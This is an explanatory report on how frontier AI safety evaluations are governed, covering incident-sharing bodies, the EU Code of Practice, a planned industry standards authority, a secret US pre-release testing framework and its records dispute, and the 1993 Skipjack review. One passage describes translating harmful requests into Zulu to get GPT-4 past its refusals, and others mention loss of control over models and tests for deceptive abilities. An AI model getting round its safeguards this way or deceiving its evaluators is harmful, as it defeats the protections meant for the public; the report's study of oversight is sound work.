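NIST planned the testing draft as a general framework to help people design suitable tests for their own systems, and nothing in such a framework needs to be secret. But a developer could follow it and still choose an easy biology test, so someone else has to decide which tests are hard enough.

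The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would develop its rules publicly but keep the evidence it collects confidential. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and elsewhere wrote the first draft. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), anyone can discuss it or suggest changes in a public repository. Companies would report AI security incidents and near misses, and SAFE would warn affected organisations, look for recurring failures, and publish advice. It might also publish tests that other companies could reuse.

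The proposal cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as an example. Pilots send NASA accounts of their own mistakes, and NASA removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. Pilots have a reason to be honest because NASA can't fine them and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish them.

AI incidents would be harder to anonymize than aviation incidents. A report about a pilot who misheard an instruction could fit any of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies could have lost control of a large group of agents running on an unreleased model. SAFE might have to wait for several similar reports before publishing, or publish only the lesson.

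### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show they comply. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting. The drafters held separate workshops for model developers, which campaign groups criticised as privileged access.

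The Code's safety chapter covers four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign must test for these risks, in many cases with independent outside evaluators, and report to the EU's AI Office. The public may get only a summary with sensitive details removed. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it, so it must show in another way that it complies.

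The Code requires rigorous evaluations but does not supply the tests. In 2024, while the Code was still a draft, Patricia Paskov and colleagues proposed a standing EU taskforce on evaluation standards within the bodies that the AI Act created. It would work towards evaluations that measure what they are meant to, produce results that hold outside the test, and give the same result when repeated. They also wanted evaluations to be portable, so that organisations other than the original evaluator could use them. Portability is difficult for dangerous subjects because every extra organisation that runs a test has to hold the test material.

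### National committees and government institutes

SC 42 is the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, and JTC 21 is its European counterpart. Outsiders must go through national bodies to reach either, but a determined person can become influential. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) describes an electrical engineer with 15 years' experience testing and operating spacecraft, who now works on standards for the non-profit SaferAI. Gealy edits an SC 42 project on benchmarking and red-teaming language models, and a preliminary one on the safety of AI models. He also co-edits JTC 21's standard on risk management. Editors must follow the committee's decisions, but they have influence because they write the text that everyone else responds to.

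Few non-profits can pay someone to work on standards for years. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported that more than half of the JTC 21 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. JTC 21's main task is to write the standards the Commission requested on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring. Developers of general-purpose models have the Code to follow instead.

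Governments also compare their methods directly. Ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have jointly tested the same models to find out how much the results depend on who runs the test. A 2025 exercise covered AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It included cybersecurity tasks, and the institutes published what they had learned about testing methods. Kenya's membership allows the microbiologist's government to take part, but she would have to reach the network through officials.

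### Two industry groups

Companies run some of the most active groups. The Linux Foundation hosts the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped set up. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will turn international standards into detailed criteria an outside assessor can check. Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot that uses one company's model on another company's servers. If all three follow the same criteria, the hospital's assessor may be able to reuse evidence from the two companies' assessments.

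Appia plans to make its specifications open, but OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement who will be able to vote on them. OpenAI also names eight other standards or industry groups it takes part in, including SC 42 and the IETF. A start-up with 20 employees could join some of these groups but couldn't send an engineer to all nine, counting Appia.

The Frontier Model Forum has a narrower membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 and launched a $10 million fund for independent safety research later that year, according to McKay's *Frontier Model Forum Announces New Executive Director*. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum has published papers on capability assessments and outside testing, as well as a classification of biology evaluations.

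In March 2025, the forum announced that its members had agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company that discovered a new way around safeguards could warn its competitors before attackers found it. Outsiders shouldn't see most of those warnings, but the forum could publish how many its members send and how long the recipients take to act.

### A biology group for rival countries

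NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, run the group with the most restricted membership. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* states that members join by invitation, after a short call about their work, and meet under the Chatham House Rule.

Even in confidence, members may discuss only information that is already lawfully public. They can't share exact prompts, ways around safeguards, laboratory instructions or unpublished test questions, even with the names removed. Confidentiality therefore protects the speakers, so a Chinese evaluator can criticise a published American test, or admit a weakness in her own, without the press reporting it. Limiting discussion to public information should also help participants comply with export rules.

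The group wants to establish when two results are comparable. Suppose a British institute and a Chinese one test the same model, and it scores 61% in Britain and 52% in China. The British team may have set the model's reasoning effort to "max" and the Chinese team to "high", and evaluators don't always report this setting. Even with the same setting, the scores might not be comparable, because one test could mainly require the model to remember facts and the other to work out why an experiment failed.

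The planned outputs include a research agenda, a classification of evaluations and a reporting template that could overlap with STREAM. In an exercise, members will also apply the same finding to a decision, such as whether to release a model. If two institutes decide differently, they can find out whether they interpreted the evidence differently, assumed different attackers or had different limits for acceptable risk. The group won't certify models or make release decisions for its members.

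The group's secret membership list is harder to justify than its rule against attributing remarks. The IAB's workshop on AI and web publishing also met under the Chatham House Rule, yet the IAB named nearly everyone who attended. Some biology evaluators may have good reasons not to reveal that they meet foreign rivals. The group could withhold their names and still publish how many members work for AI developers, governments and independent laboratories. Readers would then know whether the companies being evaluated had written much of the guidance.

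### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body with wider aims, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It is separate from the SAFE incident exchange.

The idea came from a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. As Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes it, developers would at first volunteer their models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. Industry would fund the scheme, but independent experts would have a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

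Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei instead wanted a federal agency that could block a release from the first day, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum, which he compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

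Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the White House was considering a FINRA-style body, and the companies hoped for federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

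OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, SAFA, is still a plan, and most of the public details about it come from unnamed sources.

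A Chinese financial site published a fuller account of that report, by 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It lists four proposed tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice
- accrediting auditors.

The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA would also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some, but several members doubted that it had the resources for all the testing that advanced models now need. The group hadn't agreed on how to divide the work between CAISI and SAFA.

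Accrediting auditors may be the most powerful of the four tasks. In a voluntary accord with the White House, six companies, including SAFA's three planners, promised to strengthen their internal controls. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that each company would have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and reports that they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December. If SAFA accredited such auditors, its founders could influence who was allowed to check them. In the smartcard scheme, by contrast, a certification body outside the companies licenses the laboratories and reviews their work.

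### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

FINRA is private, but the law gives it much of its power. Most brokers who deal with the public have to belong to it. FINRA normally submits proposed rule changes to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. Brokers can appeal FINRA's punishments to the SEC and then to a court.

Suppose SAFA tests a model and finds on the 29th day that it gives beginners useful help with a pathogen. The developer disagrees and releases the model two days later. A broker who defied FINRA could face a fine or lose the right to do business with the public. SAFA's planners haven't explained what SAFA could do to the developer. Publishing the finding might put pressure on the developer, but SAFA could publish it only if its rules allowed that.

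Even FINRA's legal powers haven't satisfied its critics. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites a study by SLCG, a consulting firm that works with securities lawyers. The study looked at FINRA's power to label risky brokerages as "restricted". FINRA applied the label to nobody in the first year, while SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved it. SLCG's count isn't neutral, because its clients may benefit from criticism of FINRA. A former FINRA enforcement chief also said that some large brokerages found occasional fines cheaper than obeying the rules, and AI developers could plausibly have the same incentive.

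An independent majority on the board would help only if its members stayed independent. Suppose a board has six outside experts and five industry members. If one expert hopes for a job with a developer and votes with industry, the industry side wins six to five. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) uses the term "composition drift" for a similar change on FINRA's board, where public members can acquire conflicts of interest after they join.

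The proposal would divide the work among separate organisations. Only funders outside the industry would pay for deciding what counts as "safe" or "tested". Companies would fund the shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. Developers would sign multi-year agreements covering both funding and access to their models, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result. This would remove more of the conflict of interest than adding independent directors would. But it would take longer to start than SAFA, because someone would have to find the outside money.

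SAFA's supporters can reasonably reply that the alternative this winter may be nothing. According to 李, the White House told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. A voluntary body could develop tests that a later law makes compulsory. According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepted the pragmatic argument for starting with a voluntary body but wanted a precise plan for moving to mandatory rules. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, said in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) that the White House accord was no substitute for law. The same objection applies to SAFA unless its founders set a date or a condition for handing over control.

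### Open-weight developers

Hassabis wanted the same rules for every country's models, both closed and open-weight (ones that anyone can download and run). According to 李, the planners didn't expect SAFA's first evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, but they might be included later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would set the threshold. These developers could therefore avoid the tests at first and later face standards they hadn't helped to write.

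Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated in September that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. If SAFA set a fixed threshold at the level of today's best closed models, open-weight models might reach it in roughly that time. If the threshold rose with the leading models, open-weight models could stay below it for longer, including some that were already dangerous.

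Suppose SAFA required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model within a day. Google could comply by switching off access on its own servers. An open-weight developer couldn't recall the copies people had downloaded, so it would fail however well its model did in the tests. The rule might be a sensible precaution for a model that can help someone make a pathogen, but it would also protect the three founders from cheaper competitors. Outsiders could judge it more fairly if they knew whether the committee had considered alternatives, such as stricter testing before developers release a model for download.

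Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many concerns about AI safety were sincere but that commercial interests also mattered. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez competes with them and has an interest in weaker rules, but he said he accepted the need for guardrails and objected to who was writing them. His company also signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration in which companies and governments promise to develop and follow common technical standards.

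The Paris call has a different set of participants from SAFA. Canada, France and four other countries signed it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed it.

### The case for small groups of experts

A small group can finish while its work is still useful. ISO/IEC allows 36 months for a standard. A developer that releases a model every two months would release 18 in that time. A few specialists can agree on a method in weeks, try it on a real model and correct it before the next model appears.

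Much of the expertise is also inside a few companies. Nguyen and colleagues want strong protection from industry influence, but they acknowledge that skill in testing the most advanced models has become concentrated in the private sector. They argue that no institution has yet evaluated such models at scale. A committee that excluded developers' staff would be more independent but might write tests that don't work.

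Privacy matters most when the members come from rival countries, as some do in the NTI group. Opening its meetings might add useful critics, but it would probably make existing members more careful about what they say.

These advantages are strongest when a group produces advice that others are free to ignore. A laboratory that dislikes the NTI group's template can use STREAM or write its own. If the US government required developers to pass a test, they couldn't avoid it as easily, so the people affected would have a much stronger claim to a say in it.

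### The case for letting more people in

Other countries may not accept standards they had no part in writing. Nguyen and colleagues expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to treat an American, industry-funded body as an international authority. They recommend reserving seats for allied governments and public interest groups from the start. This would also help American companies, which would have to repeat the tests abroad if foreign regulators ignored their certificates. Reserving seats for allies would still leave out China and most smaller countries, which would need another way to comment.

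Wider participation brings in people with a reason to look for rules that favor the people who wrote them. An open-weight developer would examine a withdrawal rule as closely as the AES contestants examined each other's ciphers. It might also describe every expensive safety rule as an attack on competition, so the committee would need to publish its reasons and let people with less at stake judge the dispute.

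Small companies have the most practical complaint. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and technical staff to handle a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. Giving start-ups a vote in a standards body wouldn't cover the cost of their tests. The body could help more by providing shared testing equipment, charging small developers less and holding meetings online.

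Specialists from small countries may notice dangers that those from large ones miss. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into Zulu and found that GPT-4 gave useful answers about half the time, although it refused almost all the same requests in English. A committee of American and European specialists could easily write a biology test only in English. A microbiologist in Nairobi would be more likely to suggest testing in Swahili too, and the committee could do so without showing her any of its secret questions.

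## The unpublished US framework for testing advanced models

Around 1 August 2026, the US government finished a framework under which developers can let officials examine an advanced AI model before release. The White House hasn't published the text and doesn't plan to, and it has briefed only the companies it invited. The NTI biology group, by contrast, publishes the rules it works under, though it keeps its membership list secret.

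Part of the security rules for US nuclear plants was public, so critics could read it, but critics of the AI framework have only press reports to rely on.

### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

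Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government would also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure could improve their security. The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to these partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If officials received a model on 1 March, a power company might get it on 31 March and the public some time later.

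The order classifies the cyber tests but not the framework. It also does not authorise anyone to require developers to get a licence or approval before releasing a model. Many people therefore expected something like the smartcard scheme, with secret tests and public rules.

On 3 August, the White House announced that it had met its deadline but wouldn't describe the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. An official told Axios that the government wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material "to everyone". The next day, officials briefed the invited companies and told them the text would stay private. According to Semafor, they also planned a public event to promote the framework.

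### What reporters have learned

Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from unnamed people who described the briefings to reporters. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they said the framework applies to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. They said it excludes open models and includes a promise not to restrict them after their release.

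During the review, the government would keep each model in a high-security environment, limit who could use it and log their access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more likely to apply to the released product, but it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

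The framework may miss some dangers because the order bases the threshold on cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking might fall below the threshold even if it could help a beginner grow a virus. It is unclear from the reported wording whether "national security risks" include biological ones.

Suppose a start-up has a closed model that finds flaws in banking software almost as well as the leading models. The company can ask the government whether the model is covered. Before sending a copy, it would want to know who would hold the model, whether officials could use it for their own purposes, and what would happen if they found a problem on the 29th day. The order requires conditions on confidentiality, security and use, so the framework may cover some of these points, but a company that wasn't invited to the briefing can't look up the answers.

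### The records request

The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who asks, unless the records fall under one of the law's exemptions. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of government power, asked for records about the framework on 7 August. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a government programme that works with AI companies to find and fix software flaws. On 1 September, it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director and three other parts of the government (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

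Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that the framework appeared to be unclassified, since officials had discussed it with private companies. It asked for the records by the end of September because California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without them, and investors were committing money under rules they couldn't see.

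Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a joint report to the court on 15 September. On 30 October, the cyber director's office refused to release anything, despite an agreement the two sides had made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Its letter came with an index of the 30 records it was withholding, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the contents of the index:

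| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, with a discussion of legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security information only if the government has properly classified it, as the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, explained in another case. The cyber director's office claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or the government may have classified the text later. Officials can classify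 a document even after someone has requested it, but a senior official has to be involved.

Exemption 3 applies when another law protects the information. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to report cyber threats by promising to keep their reports confidential. That protection fits information from a company better than it fits a framework that officials wrote.

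Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. The government's explanation is that it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists.

Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act protects internal discussions, legal advice and communications with the president. It applies well to the draft order, since lawyers might be less candid if they expected their advice to become public. The argument for withholding the finished framework is weaker, because a final policy isn't advice about which policy to adopt. However, the protection for presidential communications can cover final documents too.

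An agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The government maintains that the 60 pages contain no such part, not even a definition. Courts usually defer to agencies on national security, but not always. The Justice Department's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) summarises a case in which a judge criticised an intelligence office for offering "little more than boilerplate language" to justify withholding two passages. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the AI records by 6 November, and no later ruling or release seems to have been reported.

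Even without the records, the index shows that messages about trusted partners began on 25 June, about five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore approving organisations for early access before they had finished the rules for choosing them.

### CAISI stops publishing

Until June, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, gave the public some information about government testing. It published evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. On 5 May, the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the centre new models to test before release. It took the announcement down within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

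In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. The Wall Street Journal reported this in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally. Republican senator Ted Budd objected later that month. He supported a larger role for the NSA but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible, because other researchers could build on it (Budd, 2026).

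The halt was still in place in November, three months after the framework's deadline, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader. Two former officials told AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House might change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

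CAISI's DeepSeek reports covered models that were already available and warned businesses about their security flaws. A report on an unreleased American model could reveal a new method of attack or a company's plans, so the DeepSeek reports don't prove that CAISI could safely publish everything. But CAISI could publish a summary without the methods of attack after the model's release, as it could have done before June.

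### Testing the reasons for secrecy

A Semafor columnist defended the secrecy partly on the grounds that the reviews give the government early knowledge of new cyber abilities, which has strategic value in both attack and defence. Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

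This is a good reason to hide the tests, which the order already classifies. It might also justify hiding part of the framework, such as where officials store the models. It doesn't explain why the public can't read the definition of a covered model or find out how officials choose partners.

The columnist also argued that there is little to publish because no reliable method of certifying AI models as safe exists yet. He compared AI to the aircraft of the 1920s, which took decades of experience to make safe. The comparison is fair, but a body can publish an immature method and ask people to improve it, as NIST does with its zero drafts.

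This argument is also hard to reconcile with the government's legal position. If the seven pages contain no method worth hiding, releasing them shouldn't cause grave damage. They could still contain other sensitive material, such as security arrangements, but officials could redact it. The White House also doesn't keep every voluntary arrangement secret. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the White House has published the deadlines for companies' internal controls under the separate accord that six companies signed in September.

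The government has a better case for withholding the names of trusted partners. Thieves could use a public list to learn which organisations held a powerful unreleased model, and might target the one with the weakest security. Officials could still publish the selection criteria and how many partners are banks, utilities or foreign companies.

### Critics on the left and right

On 9 September, 28 groups sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories included the left-leaning Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. The groups accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions, but they wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public.

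Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute took a similar position in Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. He would withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but publish the definitions and criteria. He argued that if those stayed secret, people might suspect that a company had won approval through political connections, or that officials had rejected a model for political reasons.

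Uninvited companies may still be able to comply with the framework, because it is voluntary and they can ask the government whether their models are covered. But they may decide not to take part because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. If so, secrecy would reduce the number of models the government can examine.

It is less certain whether large developers gain an advantage. They had a chance to change the draft, and Data Privacy and Security Insider writes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reportedly submitted their edits jointly. Stan (2026) adds in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that officials largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. But the largest developers are also the most likely to face a 30-day review, and if it delays their launches, competitors with exempt models could benefit. Outsiders would need to see the obligations,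 and preferably the companies' edits, to know which effect is larger.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". His claim has some support. On 12 June, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and the company suspended two of its models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The directive didn't rely on the framework, which was still unfinished, but a developer might now be more reluctant to refuse a voluntary review.

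If refusal did carry a penalty, companies would be in the same position as Heinrich, the passenger stopped under the EU's secret list.

### Sorting the dispute

The four kinds of openness from the first section help to separate the stronger reasons for secrecy from the weaker ones:

| | What people disagree about | Who has access | Reasons for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Who can comment on the framework, attend briefings and become a trusted partner | Companies and partners that officials choose | Strong for partners' names, weak for the selection criteria |
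| Deliberation | The developers' edits and the government's legal advice | Officials, and the developers for their own edits | Strong for candid legal advice, weak for a summary of what the developers wanted changed |
| Document | Definitions, conditions of access and review procedure | Officials; invited companies have had a briefing | Possibly strong for security arrangements, weak for the rest |
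| Test material | Cyber tests, the threshold and detailed results | Officials, and developers when the government thinks it appropriate | Strong for the tests and attack details, weaker for a general summary of the results |

Deciding whether to publish the threshold is hard. Publishing it might reveal to a foreign government what the NSA considers dangerous, but officials, like developers, could change a secret threshold after seeing a model's score. Officials could reduce that risk by recording the threshold before each test and showing the record to an auditor with a security clearance.

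### What outsiders can't check

While the text is secret, outsiders can't confirm several claims about the framework, including some that its critics make:

- **The reviews are voluntary.** The order creates no duty to take part, but the framework might reveal whether a company that refuses loses something, such as a say in choosing its trusted partners.
- **Open models are exempt.** This depends on unnamed sources. A developer planning an open release would want to read the exact wording, particularly on what happens before the release.
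- **The tests are rigorous.** CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called the review of its Astra model "productive". He may be right, but neither companies nor officials have to publish the results, or even disclose that a review took place.
- **Large developers wrote the rules in their own favour.** They commented on a draft, but nobody outside can compare it with the final version.
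- **Officials favour their political allies.** The critics have shown that secrecy would make favouritism easy to hide, not that it has happened. The administration can't easily clear itself either while it withholds the criteria.
- **Publication would cause grave damage.** The judge in Protect Democracy's case can test this by reading the seven pages in private.

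## How outsiders can check confidential work

A judge can check a secret document in private on behalf of people who aren't allowed to read it. Five cryptographers did something similar in 1993, when the US government wanted the public to trust a cipher it wouldn't publish. They were right about the cipher, but they didn't report a flaw in the system that used it.

### The Skipjack review

The NSA had designed the cipher, Skipjack, for the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls and sent a locked copy of the key with them. Government agents with legal authority to listen could unlock the copy. Critics suspected that Skipjack also had a secret weakness.

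NIST invited 11 outside experts to examine the Skipjack cipher, as Gomes (1993) reported in *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe*. To take part, they had to get a security clearance and agree to speak publicly about their findings without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined, and the five who accepted came from a national laboratory, a university and three companies. One of them, David Maher, worked for AT&T on a telephone security device that used the new chip.

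In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) describe how they reviewed the Skipjack cipher. At a three-day meeting in June, the cipher's designer explained every part of it and the reasons for each choice, and the head of the NSA team that had tried to break it described the results. The reviewers then worked separately. Dorothy Denning ran statistical tests on an NSA supercomputer, with NSA staff helping to write the programs, and Stephen Kent compared Skipjack with ciphers that protected classified information. They met for three more days in July and published their report on 28 July, just over five weeks after starting.

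They reached three conclusions:

- Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than the key of DES, the government's existing cipher. If computing power halved in price every 18 months, trying every Skipjack key would take 36 years to become as cheap as trying every DES key was in 1993.
- There was no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut.
- Skipjack would still protect messages if its design leaked. The government had to keep the design secret for other reasons, including to stop people from building devices that used the cipher without giving agents a copy of the key.

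The reviewers acknowledged that a full evaluation would take many person-years. They ran some tests of their own but concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested Skipjack, so they relied heavily on the NSA's account of its own work. NIST had asked for individual findings, but the five reviewers combined theirs, so readers couldn't tell whether the reviewers had disagreed.

Outsiders couldn't examine the panel's evidence either. David Sobel's group, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, asked NIST for the records it had given the reviewers. Sobel (1993) reported that NIST had none and that any such records would be at the NSA.

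### What the panel didn't examine fully

The government had promised a review of the cipher, not of the whole Clipper system. Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a competing encryption product, told Gomes that there were many other places to tamper with messages. The reviewers agreed that the rest of the system mattered and began to look at it, but parts of it were unfinished, so they left their conclusions for a final report. In September 1996, Bill Stewart, a critic on a cryptography mailing list, was still waiting for that report.

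Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in one of those other parts. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), he recalls that the NSA gave him sample devices and agreed that he could publish his results. He didn't know how Skipjack worked, but he wanted to find out how a device made sure its user had sent the government's copy of the key.

The sender's device put the copy in a 128-bit field, and the receiver's device would not decrypt the message until it had checked the field. The check depended on a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from other data, so someone trying random fields would find one that passed after about 65,536 attempts. The receiver's device would then decrypt the message normally, but an agent who opened the field would find nothing useful.

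A user could therefore have Skipjack's protection without the government's access. The government had kept Skipjack secret partly to prevent this, but Blaze did it without learning how the algorithm worked. NIST (1994) replied that the system still met its basic design objective of protecting messages while allowing lawful wiretaps. Blaze's attack showed that people could avoid the wiretaps if they wanted to, though it didn't expose anyone's messages. Blaze thinks the project would probably have failed anyway, because it required expensive hardware and a database of keys that would attract thieves.

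The NSA declassified the Skipjack cipher on 24 June 1998. In *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) dated their first analysis the next day. By 2 July they had broken a version that lacked only three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, simple steps that combine two pieces of data. The full cipher scrambles data in 32 rounds. In *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005) showed how to attack a version with 31 rounds using about a quarter of the work of trying every key.

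Neither attack worked on the full cipher, so the panel's main judgement held up. But readers could not have learned from its report that such a small change would have ruined the design. The panel answered a narrow question correctly in five weeks, but Blaze found the flaw in the system because he could choose his own question, test a working device and publish the answer. An AI committee that asks a cleared panel whether its biology questions are correct should also let someone investigate whether developers can obtain those questions.

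### A fingerprint for the test

Suppose the committee has written 500 questions about the yeast experiment. It wants to be able to prove that it didn't replace the hard ones after seeing a model's answers. It can do this in four steps:

1. It puts the questions, answers and scoring rules in one file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. This string is the file's fingerprint.
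3. It publishes the fingerprint, with the date, before anyone takes the test.
4. When it retires the questions, it publishes the file, and anyone can calculate the fingerprint again.

If the committee had changed a single comma, the fingerprints wouldn't match. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, or to work out the questions from a fingerprint. The random number prevents people from checking guesses about the contents of a short file.

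If the questions are dangerous, the committee can't publish the file, but a cleared auditor can repeat the calculation. The committee could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each question combined with a different random number. It could later release ten harmless questions and their random numbers to prove that those questions belonged to the original set.

A matching fingerprint proves that the file hasn't changed since the committee published the fingerprint, but not that the questions are good or their answers correct. The committee could also publish fingerprints for 20 tests and later reveal only the test with the most convenient result, unless a public register links one fingerprint to each evaluation in advance. A fingerprint would not have settled the FrontierMath dispute, which was about who had seen the questions.

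### Checking a random sample

Someone still has to judge whether the questions are good, and a cleared expert may not have time to read them all. If 5% of the questions are flawed, the chance that 60 randomly chosen ones are all sound is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. An expert who checks 60 will find at least one flawed question about 95% of the time.

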